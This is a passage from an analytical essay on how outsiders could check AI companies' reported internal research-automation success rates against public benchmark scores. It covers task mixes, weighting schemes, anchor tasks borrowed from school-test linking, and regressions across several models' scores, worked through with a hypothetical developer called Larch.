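Codebase size matters because a two-hour fix in a small program may be much easier for a model than a two-hour fix in a million lines of code. Whether a task's result can be checked also matters, because most public tests score answers automatically. Chan and colleagues point out that real research has vaguer goals and needs coordination between projects. Much of it may therefore have no counterpart in public tests.

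Reweighting can't account for kinds of tasks that public tests leave out. Suppose a quarter of Larch's long tasks, or 10% of all its tasks, are of such a kind. The model's success rate on them could be anywhere from 0% to 100% as far as the outsider knows, so the prediction of 62% becomes a range from 58% to 68%.

How a developer defines a task can change the reported mix even when the work is the same. If each request counts as a task, a researcher who splits an eight-hour job into eight requests adds eight short tasks, while a colleague who requests the whole job at once adds one long task. Outsiders would also need to know what the data omit. OpenAI says its figures on coding agents cover most but not all use, and doesn't give the missing share. Agent logs also leave out everything researchers do without an agent, so the mix of tasks in them may differ from the mix in research as a whole.

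A very detailed table would have too few tasks in each cell. Six kinds of task, three lengths, three sizes of codebase and two answers on checking make 108 cells. A sample of 15,000 tasks, the size of Anthropic's, would average about 139 tasks per cell, but a sample of 1,000 would average about nine. Larch could publish the full table of kind by length and give the other features as percentages within each cell.

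### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

Companies and the writers of public tests can compare their mixes of tasks only if they use the same categories. Economists who study automation usually rely on O*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs and the tasks they involve. Epoch AI found O*NET's descriptions too vague for this purpose. The job closest to AI research, computer and information research scientist, has just 15 tasks, such as analysing problems and developing solutions involving computer hardware and software.

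It therefore made its own list, published in June 2026, from a literature review and brainstorming. The sixty-odd tasks fall into six categories:

- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications
- Build: code and datasets
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and the systems that serve models to users
- Analyse: experiments, models, deployment and outside work
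- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions

Each category has subcategories. "Run", for example, divides into monitoring runs, keeping large clusters of hardware working, and keeping the service reliable for users. Epoch AI considered sorting tasks by stage of model development instead, but tasks such as writing code for experiments would have appeared under several stages.

When Epoch AI was unsure whether to divide a task, it asked whether AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times. This rule suits reweighting because it tends to produce categories within which a model succeeds at similar rates. If public test writers labelled their tasks with the same categories, outsiders could reweight public scores to match a company's mix of tasks and see which parts of the job no public test covers.

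Epoch AI also rates each task by automation level:

| Level | What AI contributes |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Occasional help, such as looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | Real improvements to parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Large parts of the task under close human direction |
| 4 | Most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
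| 5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement |

The levels are less useful for calibration than the categories. They describe how people and AI divide the work, which has no fixed relation to the success rate. An agent could work at level 4 and fail half the time, as long as its supervisor catches the failures. The levels are also ranked but not evenly spaced, and an average level of 3 could describe a company that does all its work at level 3 or one that does half at level 5 and half at level 1.

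Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and suggests that internal tests could give them a firmer basis. It presents the list as a first attempt and has asked AI researchers to report tasks it missed or described wrongly. It also warns that a list based on how people work now could become obsolete, since AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. For instance, they might never need to write a memo of key findings if they have other ways to share results. Even with a complete list, someone would still have to measure how well AI does each task.

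OpenAI has used Epoch AI's categories to sort the output of its coding agents. Anthropic has applied only Epoch AI's automation levels, to a list of tasks drawn from its own records. Epoch AI's scheme is the closest the field has to a shared standard, but outsiders can't yet use it to compare the two companies' mixes of internal tasks.

### Tokens, tasks or staff hours

A company that sorts its work into categories still has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose Larch's research consists of three activities.

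| Activity | Automation level | Share of tasks | Share of agent tokens | Share of staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring runs | 4 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Writing experiment code | 3 | 40% | 78% | 40% |
| Deciding which experiments to run | 1 | 10% | 2% | 50% |

At Larch, AI leads only the monitoring, which accounts for 50% of research tasks, 20% of tokens and 10% of hours. Larch could truthfully announce any of these figures as the share of its research that AI leads.

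Tokens measure where the agents' effort goes. When OpenAI sorted agent tokens by Epoch AI's categories, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January 2026. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the agents' output. This is weak evidence that people still do most of the planning, because an agent may use only a few hundred tokens to decide what to try next. Work that staff do without AI produces no tokens, so a token count can't show how much of the research is done that way.

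Counts of tasks include that work if the company samples from more than agent logs, but they depend on how finely it divides each job. Staff hours come closest to the share *p* in Amdahl's law, so they are the best of the three for estimating how much AI could speed up research. However, an activity's share of staff hours shrinks as AI takes it over. If monitoring takes 10 of a researcher's 40 hours and AI reduces it to one hour of supervision, its share falls from 25% to about 3%. Larch could avoid this by using the hours each activity took in an earlier period, or an estimate of the hours it would take without AI.

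Tasks could also be weighted by computing power, but this would make some research look much smaller than it is. IT之家 reports Anthropic's warning that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so its share of computing power doesn't represent the total effort behind it.

Few companies record how researchers spend their hours in this much detail. Chan and colleagues propose software that tracks the time automatically, although someone would first have to develop it and address the loss of privacy. Asking researchers in a survey which tasks they do, and how often, would be cheaper but less exact.

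Larch could publish the number of tasks, tokens and hours in each category instead of choosing a single weight, so that readers could use whichever suited their question. They could also combine the weights with success rates, as Anthropic does for other occupations in its Economic Index report. To estimate how much of a job Claude can perform, Anthropic weights the tasks Claude covers by Claude's success rate and by each task's importance to the job. This gives different results from counting the tasks people use Claude for.

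### Tasks with no known outcome

Some tasks end without anyone knowing whether the agent succeeded. If a company knows the outcome for a share *k* of its tasks, and a share *c* of those succeeded, the success rate over all tasks lies between

*kc* and *kc* + (1 − *k*).

If Larch's 45% covers only the 70% of its sessions with a known outcome, the true rate is between 31.5% and 61.5%. This range is 30 points wide because 30% of the outcomes are unknown, and adding sessions won't narrow it if that share stays the same.

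Changes in the share of sessions with unknown outcomes can also make a trend meaningless. Suppose Larch establishes the outcome of 90% of sessions in the next quarter, and 50% of those succeeded. The published rate has risen from 45% to 50%, but the true rate is now somewhere between 45% and 55%. The true rate could have fallen by as much as 16.5 points or risen by as much as 23.5.

Unknown outcomes also complicate reweighting, because they are unlikely to be spread evenly across tasks. Suppose Larch can't establish the outcome of 10% of its shortest tasks, 20% of the middle group and 50% of the longest, or 30% overall. The longest tasks then make up 40% of all Larch's tasks but only 29% of those with a known outcome. If Larch's 45% covers only tasks with a known outcome, an outsider should reweight the public score to the mix of those tasks, which gives 67% instead of 62%. Length then explains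 only 12 points of the gap, leaving 22. A company should therefore give the number of unknown outcomes for every cell of its table.

Larch could also have its researchers examine a random sample of the unknown sessions. If they examined 200 and found that 30% had succeeded, the estimated success rate for all sessions would be 31.5% plus 30% of the 30% that were unknown, or 40.5%. Sampling would add a margin of about 2 points either way, instead of a 30-point range. This works only if the researchers can reach a verdict on nearly all 200, and the calculation assumes that the classifier judged the other sessions correctly.

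### Would the mix reveal research plans?

If the share of Larch's work going into one kind of training data rose suddenly, competitors could infer what Larch thinks is promising. Anthropic redacted METR's report for a similar reason, according to the statement ETV Bharat printed. A table of all sixty or more of Epoch AI's tasks, updated monthly, might well reveal this kind of information.

Broad categories would reveal much less. OpenAI has published a breakdown of agent tokens by kind of research work, so at least one company considers some detail safe to publish. Anthropic releases detailed data on how customers use Claude with its Economic Index, including breakdowns by country and region. That is a good precedent for protecting individuals' privacy, though customers' tasks don't expose Anthropic's own research plans.

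Merging groups makes the prediction less accurate. If Larch combined its two shorter groups into one group for tasks under four hours, the public success rate for that group would be 83% and the prediction would be 66% instead of 62%. Merging the two longer groups would give a prediction of 68%. Since outsiders can learn little about a task's subject from its length, Larch should report lengths in detail and group the kinds of task broadly. Six kinds and three or four lengths would probably be enough to make reweighting useful without naming a research direction.

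Statistical agencies often withhold any cell with very few cases, and Larch could do the same for cells with fewer than 50 tasks. But publishing totals could reveal a withheld count. If a row has 400 tasks and the published cells add up to 380, the missing cell must have 20. To prevent this, Larch could merge its small cells into a group called "other" and publish only the combined number. However, the rarest tasks are often the longest and most open-ended, and public scores are least reliable on those tasks. If "other" held 8% of all tasks, outsiders would have up to 8 percentage points of extra uncertainty.

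Publishing the mix of internal tasks six months late would make it less useful to competitors while preserving most of its value for calibration. To estimate how public scores relate to internal results, outsiders need both figures for the same model and period, but the figures can be old. Outsiders could still go wrong by applying the old relation to a new model after the work has changed. OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, so six months is a long time in this field. Larch could publish the share of tasks of each length promptly and the full table after the delay.

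Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. Totals would help track automation, but outsiders couldn't use them to calibrate any one company's claim. They also do little to keep each company's figures confidential when few companies contribute. With only two, each could subtract its own figures from the totals to get the other's.

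Larch could keep its mix secret and still remove the effect of task length from its score. Epidemiologists use a similar method to compare countries with older and younger populations, applying each country's death rate at each age to the same reference population. Larch could apply its internal success rates of 75%, 50% and 25% to the public mix of 60/30/10 and publish only the result, 62.5%. That is 16.5 points below the public score of 79%, a gap that length can't explain. Outsiders would learn nothing about Larch's priorities, but they would have to trust its arithmetic, and they couldn't use the figure to predict how often the next model will succeed on Larch's actual work.

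### When staff delegate harder work

A fixed reference mix also makes overall success rates comparable over time. OpenAI found that its researchers were increasingly giving agents longer and higher-level tasks. Such a change can hide progress completely. Suppose that one quarter earlier, Larch's mix was 40/40/20 and its success rates were 70%, 40% and 20%, for an overall rate of 48%. The success rates have since risen to 75%, 50% and 25%, but the mix has changed to 20/40/40, so the overall rate has fallen to 45%. If Larch had kept the earlier mix as its reference, it would have reported a rise from 48% to 55%.

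The reference mix will go out of date as agents take on work that hardly existed when the company chose it. Price indexes have the same problem with new products, and the usual remedy is to update the weights at set intervals and publish results under both the old and new weights for an overlapping period. Larch could do this once a year.

A fixed mix of tasks can't correct for work getting harder within the same group. Anthropic found signs of this among its customers in a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It compared tasks with freelance job postings and estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25%, with increases in almost every kind of work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also found that Claude Code was working on its own for longer. Both results suggest that people ask for more as the tools improve,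 even within the same kind of work, though neither value nor running time is the same as difficulty.

This would make a company's success rates understate the improvement in its models. Success rates can also overstate the improvement, since researchers who learn what an agent is good at may give it more tasks that suit it. Larch could look for either effect by randomly sampling tasks from the same cell in two different quarters and asking its researchers to rate their difficulty without knowing each task's date.

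## How could shared tasks connect public and internal scores?

After correcting for task length, an outsider would expect Larch's model to succeed on 62% of the company's internal tasks, but Larch reports 45%. To find out what causes the 17-point gap, Larch and outsiders could run some of the same tasks, called anchor tasks, in both the public and internal settings. School testing has used anchors for decades to compare scores from different exams. This process, known as linking, has had both successes and failures.

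### Joining two tests with common items

The US National Research Council's *Uncommon Measures* (1999), a report to Congress on comparing school tests, uses the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula to introduce linking, which converts scores on one test to the scale of another. The temperature formula is exact because both scales measure temperature. Two reading exams rarely measure quite the same skills, so testers have to estimate the conversion from students' scores, and the estimate always has some error. In one common design, one group of students takes exams A and C while another takes B and C. Scores on C, the anchor exam, show how much stronger one group is than the other, so testers can work out how much of the difference between scores on A and B is due to the exams.

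For the arithmetic, testers often use item response theory, which gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty. In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, the probability of success is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

The probability of success, P, is 50% when ability equals difficulty. Both are measured in logits, the unit of the natural logarithm of the odds of success. Making a task one logit harder divides any test-taker's odds by about 2.7. METR's time horizons come from a similar model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) sets each task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, whereas item response theory normally estimates difficulty from the results.

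The formula contains only the difference between ability and difficulty. If Larch's tasks were one logit harder than the public ones, and its tools made the model one logit more able, the two success rates would be the same. Internal scores alone can't separate these effects, but an anchor can help because the task itself stays the same. Suppose the model passes an anchor in 15 of 20 runs outside Larch and 10 of 20 inside. Its log-odds fall from ln 3 to 0, so the anchor is 1.10 logits harder in Larch's setting. The shift between the settings is the average of these differences over *n* anchors:

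shift = (1/*n*) Σ (difficulty inside − difficulty outside).

A drop from 62% to 45% is a shift of about 0.69 logits, which halves the odds of success. If the anchors show this shift and represent Larch's internal work, an outsider can apply the same shift to the next model. Suppose that model scores 75% on public tasks after reweighting. Its odds of success on those tasks are 3 to 1, and halving them gives 1.5 to 1, or a predicted internal score of 60%.

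This conversion is slightly rough because a given shift changes scores on very easy and very hard tasks by fewer percentage points. Applying the shift to each length group and then averaging is more accurate, and gives 48% instead of 45% for Larch's current model.

This calculation doesn't require human times for the anchors, since each anchor is compared only with itself. That removes a large source of error in reweighting. Larch would still need rough times to check that its anchors take about as long as its other tasks.

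### How many anchors are enough?

Anchors won't all shift by the same amount. One might depend on a tool that Larch's harness lacks, while another might be easier in internal testing because Larch allows more time. If the differences have a standard deviation of *s*, the standard error of the shift is *s*/√*n*. The table uses assumed values of 0.69 for the average difference and 0.8 for *s*.

| Anchors | Standard error | 95% range for the shift | Predicted internal score |
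|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 | −0.01 to 1.39 | 29% to 62% |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.34 to 1.04 | 37% to 54% |
| 60 | 0.10 | 0.49 to 0.89 | 40% to 50% |

An outsider can exclude a shift of zero with twenty anchors but not with five, and even with twenty the prediction still covers 17 points. The uncertainty with five is understated, because the outsider also has to estimate *s* from the same five tasks, which widens the range to about −0.30 to 1.68.

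PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds, treats this uncertainty as a separate kind of error. It repeats some questions from one round to the next to keep its scale constant. Monseur and Berezner explain that any set of common questions would give the same conversion between rounds if the Rasch model were exactly right. In practice it never is, so PISA adds a "linking error" for the choice of questions, and the OECD includes it when deciding whether a change in scores is significant. Developers would need to account for their choice of anchors in the same way.

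Part of the spread between anchors is noise from having few runs. If the true success rate is 50% and the model makes *r* runs in each setting, noise alone gives the difference between settings a standard deviation of about √(8/*r*). With eight runs in each setting, roughly the number METR used for each model and task in 2025, this standard deviation is 1.0, which is more than the spread of 0.8 in the example. With twenty runs it is 0.63, which leaves a standard deviation of about 0.49 for real differences between anchors.

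Larch would gain more from adding anchors than from repeating the ones it has. Running twenty anchors twenty times in each setting takes 800 runs and gives a standard error of 0.18. Another 800 runs would reduce the standard error to about 0.15 if Larch repeated the same anchors, and to 0.13 if it added twenty new ones.

Repeated runs may be even less useful than this calculation suggests. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analyzed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. When a system attempted a task several times, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The researchers would have expected about 60% if runs were independent and the success rate depended only on the system and how long the task takes humans. An anchor that the model always passes in both settings provides very little information about the shift.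 If only 17% of candidates gave mixed results, Larch would need to try about 118 to find twenty.

But it should not throw out the rest after seeing the results. A task that the model always passes outside and never passes inside is strong evidence of a shift, even though its log-odds are infinite and so give no usable difference for that task alone. Fitting the item response model to all the runs together uses such tasks. Larch could also run several of its models on each anchor, since a task that one model always fails may give mixed results for another.

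Outsiders can check all of this only if Larch publishes the number of runs and successes for each anchor in each setting, not just the average shift. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing task-by-task results across AI testing, and warns that statistical models that assume a single ability need careful validation. If Larch's setting makes engineering tasks easier and research tasks harder, one average shift could be close to zero and wrong for both.

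### Public tasks inside, internal tasks outside

Larch could run public tasks in its own setting or release old internal tasks for outsiders to run in theirs. Companies will probably prefer to run public tasks because that reveals none of their code, but the two approaches measure different things.

When Larch runs a public task with its own harness and grader, the task's content stays the same, so any change in the score must come from the setting. Suppose the model succeeds on 70% of the public tasks inside Larch and 62% outside, both weighted to Larch's mix of task lengths. Larch's setting has then made the tasks 0.36 logits easier, so it can't explain why the internal score is lower. Something about the internal tasks must be lowering the score by 25 points, or 1.05 logits.

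| | Public harness and grader | Larch's harness and grader |
|---|---|---|
| Public tasks | 62% | 70% |
| Internal tasks | 36% (predicted) | 45% |

An outsider who relied only on these anchors would predict an internal score of 70%, far above the actual 45%. Running more public tasks would make that prediction more precise but no more accurate, because none of them involves Larch's code. The 25-point difference gives the size of the missing effect but not its cause. The model may struggle with unfamiliar libraries, Larch's instructions may be vague, or the company may have underestimated how long its tasks take.

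Outsiders need some of the internal tasks to separate these causes. Larch could release tasks that it no longer has to keep secret, with the code as it stood when the work began. Outsiders could run them under the public harness and compare the results with those for public tasks of similar length. This would show how the content of the tasks affects the results when the setting is the same. They could also time people on the tasks, or add documentation and see how far the success rate rises.

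Outsiders could also use the released tasks to check whether Larch's setting has the same effect on public and internal tasks. If it does, they should get about 36% on the internal ones, as in the table. If they get 45%, Larch's harness helps with public code but not with the company's own, so the shift from public tasks doesn't apply to internal work.

METR tried a small version of this with its own code. Kwa, West and colleagues gave three models five recent issues from an internal repository, splitting one issue in two. Staff who maintained the code graded each solution as if reviewing a colleague's work, and the researchers compared the results with what METR's main test suite predicted for tasks of that length. The prediction was about right when they measured length by how long outside contractors took, but too high when they used the maintainers' times. Contractors took 5 to 18 times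 as long as maintainers.

The easiest issue for maintainers, adding simple comments to ten Python files, took them about five minutes. A contractor took 93 minutes, and no model completed it in about 30 attempts. The models seemed to know the relevant tools better than the contractors but had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase. Public tasks rarely test this because most are self-contained. Reweighting by task length would also give misleading results if Larch timed its own staff while public test writers timed newcomers.

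METR's experiment is too small to estimate a shift, because only two of its six tasks gave informative results. On three of the others, every model scored zero in every run, and on the comment-writing task the best average was 0.02 out of 1. The experiment does suggest that human grading can be practical. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade a run, so grading twenty runs on each of twenty anchor tasks would take them about 23 hours, or longer if the tasks were bigger. Their grades also agreed with each other much more closely than contractors' grades did, with correlations of 88% to 91% compared with 50% to 60%.

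### Lessons from school tests

In 1997, Congress asked the National Research Council whether a single scale could be used to compare the country's many school tests with one another and with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a national test taken by a sample of students. The council concluded that it couldn't. Even a link between two tests is valid only under limited conditions, which depend on the tests' content, format, margins of error and uses, and on the consequences of a good or bad result. A public benchmark and a company's internal work differ in most of these respects, so no general conversion between the two is likely to work without shared tasks chosen to link them.

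Linking succeeded when the tests were similar. In the Anchor Test Study of the early 1970s, researchers linked eight reading tests that made up almost 90% of those the states were using. The first phase alone involved 200,000 students, and the study cost the government a million dollars. Each student in the linking phase took two tests, and the resulting tables converted scores between tests with reasonable accuracy. But the study was obsolete by the time it came out, mainly because the publishers had changed their tests. AI companies change their harnesses and models far more often than publishers revise school tests.

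A study in North Carolina is closer to running public tasks inside a company. Researchers added two blocks of old NAEP questions to a short version of the state's mathematics test and gave it to 2,824 students. The resulting link between the two tests predicted the state's average NAEP score with only modest error. The link was inappropriate for individual students because different ethnic groups needed separate adjustments of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Similarly, a good set of anchors might predict Larch's overall success rate and still be wrong about one team's work.

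Links between tests also became less accurate over time. In North Carolina and Kentucky, scores later rose somewhat more on the state tests than on NAEP. The National Research Council attributes this to lessons matching the state tests more closely, while NAEP, which had no consequences for schools, remained about as difficult as before. A company that trained its models on its own kind of work could cause the same drift. Its internal success rate would rise faster than its public scores, so a prediction made with an old shift would be too low. Training aimed at public tests would have the opposite effect.

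The US Department of Education compares state standards without using common questions. Each state sets its own pass mark for "proficient", so a high pass rate may mean only that the mark is low. *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (Yee and Cramer, 2026) gives an example in which 70% of a state's students reach its standard. The top 70% of that state's students score at least 241 on NAEP, so the report treats 241 as equivalent to the state's pass mark. In 2022, most states' standards for "proficient" fell within the lower NAEP level, "Basic". NCES, the department's statistics centre, describes an earlier round of these comparisons as "approximate, but credible" and advises interpreting them with caution.

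The comparison works because the tests cover the same large population of students. The centre checks this assumption and drops states that fail it. For eighth-grade mathematics, it dropped eleven states (counting the District of Columbia) because too many of their students took a different test and the results were mixed together. A company has too few models to match distributions this way, but the models themselves can link the tests, as in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025).

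States that use the same test and the same pass mark can still have different NAEP equivalents, partly because they teach different things. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore adopt identical internal tasks and still need separate links, so an outsider who estimated the shift at one company shouldn't apply it to the other.

### Choosing valid anchors

For an anchor set to give a trustworthy shift, it has to meet five conditions:

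- Representative content: the anchors should cover the same kinds and lengths of task as the internal work, in similar proportions.
- Same version: both settings should use identical instructions, starting files and software packages, except where the harness is what Larch means to compare.
- Unseen in training: the model should not have trained on the task or its solution.
- Suitable difficulty: the model should succeed on some runs and fail on others.
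- Advance choice: Larch should fix the list before anyone knows the results.

Unrepresentative content causes an error that a larger sample can't reduce. If all Larch's anchors are bug fixes, running hundreds of them will give a precise shift for bug fixes, but that may be far from the shift for designing experiments. The National Research Council gives the same warning about applying a link estimated in one state to another with a different curriculum.

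Small differences between versions of a task can affect scores more than expected. After NAEP changed several details of its reading test in 1984, the 1986 results showed large drops among 9- and 17-year-olds. Later studies found several very small effects, none of which could have caused the drops alone. An AI task has at least as many details that can change, such as a package version or a sentence in the instructions.

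Training on an anchor usually hides a real shift rather than creating a false one, because the same model runs in both settings. If the model has memorised the solution, it may pass every time with either harness, and Larch will appear to have no shift. For internal tasks, the effect could go the other way. If a developer trained a model on its own code, the developer's old tasks would be easier for that model than similar tasks from elsewhere, and outsiders would underestimate the effect of private code.

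The information from each run is proportional to P(1 − P), which is greatest when the success rate P is 50%. At 95% it is about a fifth as much, so Larch would need about five times as many runs to measure the anchor equally well. Difficulty is hard to judge in advance from human time alone. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks with the same human time vary considerably in difficulty for AI, and that among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones are barely harder on average. Larch could instead use an earlier model's success rates to choose tasks that should be neither trivial nor impossible for its successor.

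Choosing anchors after seeing the results can hide a gap. Suppose Larch tries 40 tasks whose differences average 0.69 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and publishes only the 20 with the smallest differences. If the differences follow a normal distribution, those 20 will average about 0.05. They will also vary less than the full set, with a standard error of about 0.11. An outsider would therefore conclude with some confidence that Larch's setting and the public one are almost equivalent, even though every published result was true.

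A similar worry arose in California, where a proposal would have let school districts pick a test from an approved list and use links between the tests to compare results. Many people feared districts would pick whichever test best matched their lessons, because high scores could earn schools money. The state dropped the plan and chose one test for everyone.

Larch could avoid suspicion by publishing a list of eligible tasks, described only by kind and length, and letting an outsider draw the anchors at random from each group. Larch could exclude tasks that contain trade secrets, as long as it did so before the draw and disclosed how many it excluded from each group.

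### Tasks that could serve as anchors now

RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks, is the most obvious public candidate for shared tasks. Google DeepMind already reports scores on it, so adding results from its internal harness would be a fairly small step. Its tasks are also closer to AI research than those in most coding tests. If Anthropic ran its speed test alongside the similar task in RE-Bench, outsiders could compare the private test with a public version.

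Seven tasks are too few, however. With a standard deviation of 0.8, they would give a standard error of 0.30, and the 95% range around a shift of 0.69 would just include zero after allowing for the small sample. All seven are also nominally eight hours long, so they can't show whether the shift differs for shorter work. Because they come with their own code, they can't measure the effect of a company's private code.

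RE-Bench has been public since 2024, so models have had plenty of opportunity to learn its solutions. Models have also improved a great deal since then, so Larch should first check whether its latest one still fails some of the tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues count a run as a success if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. If a model always meets that threshold, its success rate gives no information about the shift. Unlike a test scored only pass or fail, RE-Bench has continuous underlying scores, so Larch could raise the threshold in both settings or compare the scores directly.

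Tasks from public code repositories are much more plentiful. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) contains 1,865 coding problems that people have checked. Of these, 731 are public, 858 are similar problems from other repositories, held back to detect overfitting, and 276 come from start-ups' private code. Larch could run a random sample of the public problems in its own setting and easily reach twenty or even sixty anchors. It should favour machine learning repositories, because success at fixing a website's code is weak evidence of ability in AI research.

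The 276 private problems could give a rough idea of how much unfamiliar code lowers a model's score. They went through the same checks as the public ones, so differences in grading should be small. But they are different problems from different companies, so any gap could be due to their difficulty. The makers can't release them for legal reasons. A company willing to publish an old task may also be unable to, for example when someone else owns part of the code.

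The main problem with public repositories is leakage, because the real fix is usually online. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), a paper on generating coding tasks, describes two tests that try to avoid this. SWE-rebench continually collects fresh tasks from GitHub. DeepSWE has 113 original tasks across 91 open-source repositories, and its makers wrote new solutions that they did not merge into the public code. Both methods reduce the chance that the model has seen the answer, but neither prevents training on similar tasks. METR (2026) points out in a note on the limits of time horizons that anything a program can grade can also become a training environment. A model may therefore be unusually good at the kind of task that is convenient to use as a public anchor.

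Shared tasks drawn from internal work that a company has since open-sourced would bring outsiders much closer to the work behind internal results. When a company publishes a library it built for its own use, the code's history may contain hundreds of real tasks with solutions by its staff. Sharing these tasks would reveal nothing new, because the code is already public. If the company had tested a model on some of them while the code was private, it could publish the results, and outsiders could run the same model on the same starting code.

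A later model may have trained on the published library, so outsiders would need a model whose training data ended before the release, and the developer would have to keep that model available. The tasks are also likely to be unrepresentative, because companies tend to open-source finished tools, not failed experiments or the code that trains their best models. These tasks could show how well a model handles an unfamiliar codebase, but they would provide less evidence about open-ended research.

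OpenAI's fixed test sets could supply more representative tasks. Once the code was out of date, OpenAI could release some older tasks from its pull-request set, which already have hidden tests. The 20 problems in OpenAI-Proof Q&A would be harder to use, because if a model always fails most of them, very few would give informative results.

### Replacing anchors

An internal task can reliably link public and internal scores only until developers train their next models on it. Larch could record its current model's results, publish the tasks, and let outsiders test the same model, whose training ended before the tasks were published. The next model would need new tasks, so if Larch released twenty for each of four models a year, it would use up eighty internal tasks. An outside evaluator could keep the tasks private so they last longer, but then the public couldn't inspect them.

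Public anchors can stay in use for longer, but Larch has to watch for leakage and saturation. To detect leakage, it could keep a matched set of unpublished tasks, as SWE-Bench Pro does, and compare the model's scores on the two sets. If the score rises by 20 points on the public tasks but only 5 on the matched ones, the model was probably trained on the public tasks or close copies. Saturation is easier to see, because the model passes an anchor in nearly every run in both settings. Larch should then schedule a replacement and continue to report the old anchor's result until the replacement is in use.

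Replacing every anchor at once would make changes in the shift hard to interpret. Suppose the shift falls from 0.69 to 0.40 between two models. With twenty new anchors, the change has a standard error of about 0.25, so the fall of 0.29 could easily be due to the choice of tasks. With the same twenty anchors, much of the variation between tasks cancels out. If the changes on individual anchors have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is only 0.09, which is small enough to make the fall clear.

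PISA has dealt with the same problem. For its 2022 round, it released some reading questions and rebuilt the affected blocks from the remaining ones. The OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) describes this as a way to keep the changes small. Larch could keep thirty public anchors and replace ten every six months, so each would last eighteen months unless it leaked or became too easy. Larch could report the shift separately for the twenty anchors carried over and the ten new ones, to let outsiders see whether the replacements behaved differently.

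Six months may be too long for a field that moves this quickly. Using models from 2024, Kwa, West and colleagues estimated that time horizons doubled every 143 days on METR's tasks but about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, another public set of coding problems. At those rates, the ratio between the two horizons would change about sixfold in a year. Some of the difference may come from how each test estimates human time, since SWE-bench Verified may underestimate how long contractors would take on its easier tasks. A fixed conversion between the tests would still have become very inaccurate. Larch should therefore rerun its anchors with every major model or change of harness, even if it replaces the tasks less often.

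## Can the same models' scores on both test sets supply the connection?

Published anchor tasks become less reliable over time because developers can train on them. Larch could keep all its tasks private by connecting the two test sets through shared models instead of shared tasks. It would run several models on its internal set and publish only their scores. Outsiders would run the same models on a public set and look for a rule that converts one list of scores into the other. The scores of older models reveal very little about Larch's research plans, and producing them takes only some computing time.

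### A line through six models

Suppose Larch publishes internal scores for six models. Four are its own, and two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| Model | Public score | Internal score |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight A | 30% | 8% |
| Larch 1 | 42% | 14% |
| Open-weight B | 52% | 17% |
| Larch 2 | 63% | 30% |
| Larch 3 | 71% | 33% |
| Larch 4 (current) | 79% | 45% |

Percentages can't go below 0 or above 100, so it makes more sense to fit a straight line to the log-odds:

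ln(*I* / (1 − *I*)) = *a* + *b* ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)),

where *P* is the public score and *I* the internal one. Least squares gives *a* = −1.55 and *b* = 1.02. Since *b* is close to 1, every model's odds of success on internal tasks are about a fifth of its odds on public tasks.

With only the current model's scores, an outsider could not choose between rules that predicted 51%, 56% and 66% for a future model with a public score of 90%. Using all six models' scores gives a prediction of 67%, with a 95% range of 56% to 76%. The rule that predicted 51% is very unlikely to be right, and the one that predicted 56% is at the edge of the range.

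Outsiders can test the line on a model whose score they already know. A line through the five weaker models predicts 45% for Larch 4, which matches the reported score. One good prediction is encouraging but could be luck. The line also doesn't show which of the possible causes explains the gap.

### How many models, and how different?

With only Larch's three strongest models, the 95% range for the same prediction would run from 2% to 99%. A line can fit any two points exactly, so three models give only one independent piece of information about how far models' scores fall from it.

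Six models are also much less useful if they are all about equally good. If their public scores all fell between 71% and 79%, the range would widen from 56–76% to 43–84%, even if the scatter around the line stayed the same. Larch should therefore include a few weak models, although it has no other reason to test them.

Each score has its own error too. In log-odds, the standard error of a score *P* from *n* tasks is about

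1 / √(*nP*(1 − *P*)).

For a score of 10% on 20 problems, the size of OpenAI-Proof Q&A, the standard error is 0.75. The typical scatter around Larch's line is only 0.11, so a test that small would be almost useless here. Errors in the public scores also matter, because they make the fitted line too flat. With 100 public tasks, the standard error at 79% is about 0.25, which has little effect when the models differ as much as Larch's six. If the models' true public scores ranged only from 71% to 79%, the same error would shrink the slope to about a third of its true value.

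Anthropic has already published a small amount of this kind of data. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 69% on an internal compiler test and Opus 4.6 scored 66%. The card for Opus 5 adds scores of 70% for Opus 4.7 and 81% for Opus 5. Outsiders can run all four models on public tests, but three of the four internal scores are within five points of one another, so the slope would depend almost entirely on Opus 5. A score for Opus 4.8 would help fill the gap, but Anthropic left this group of tests out of that model's card.

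### Running identical versions

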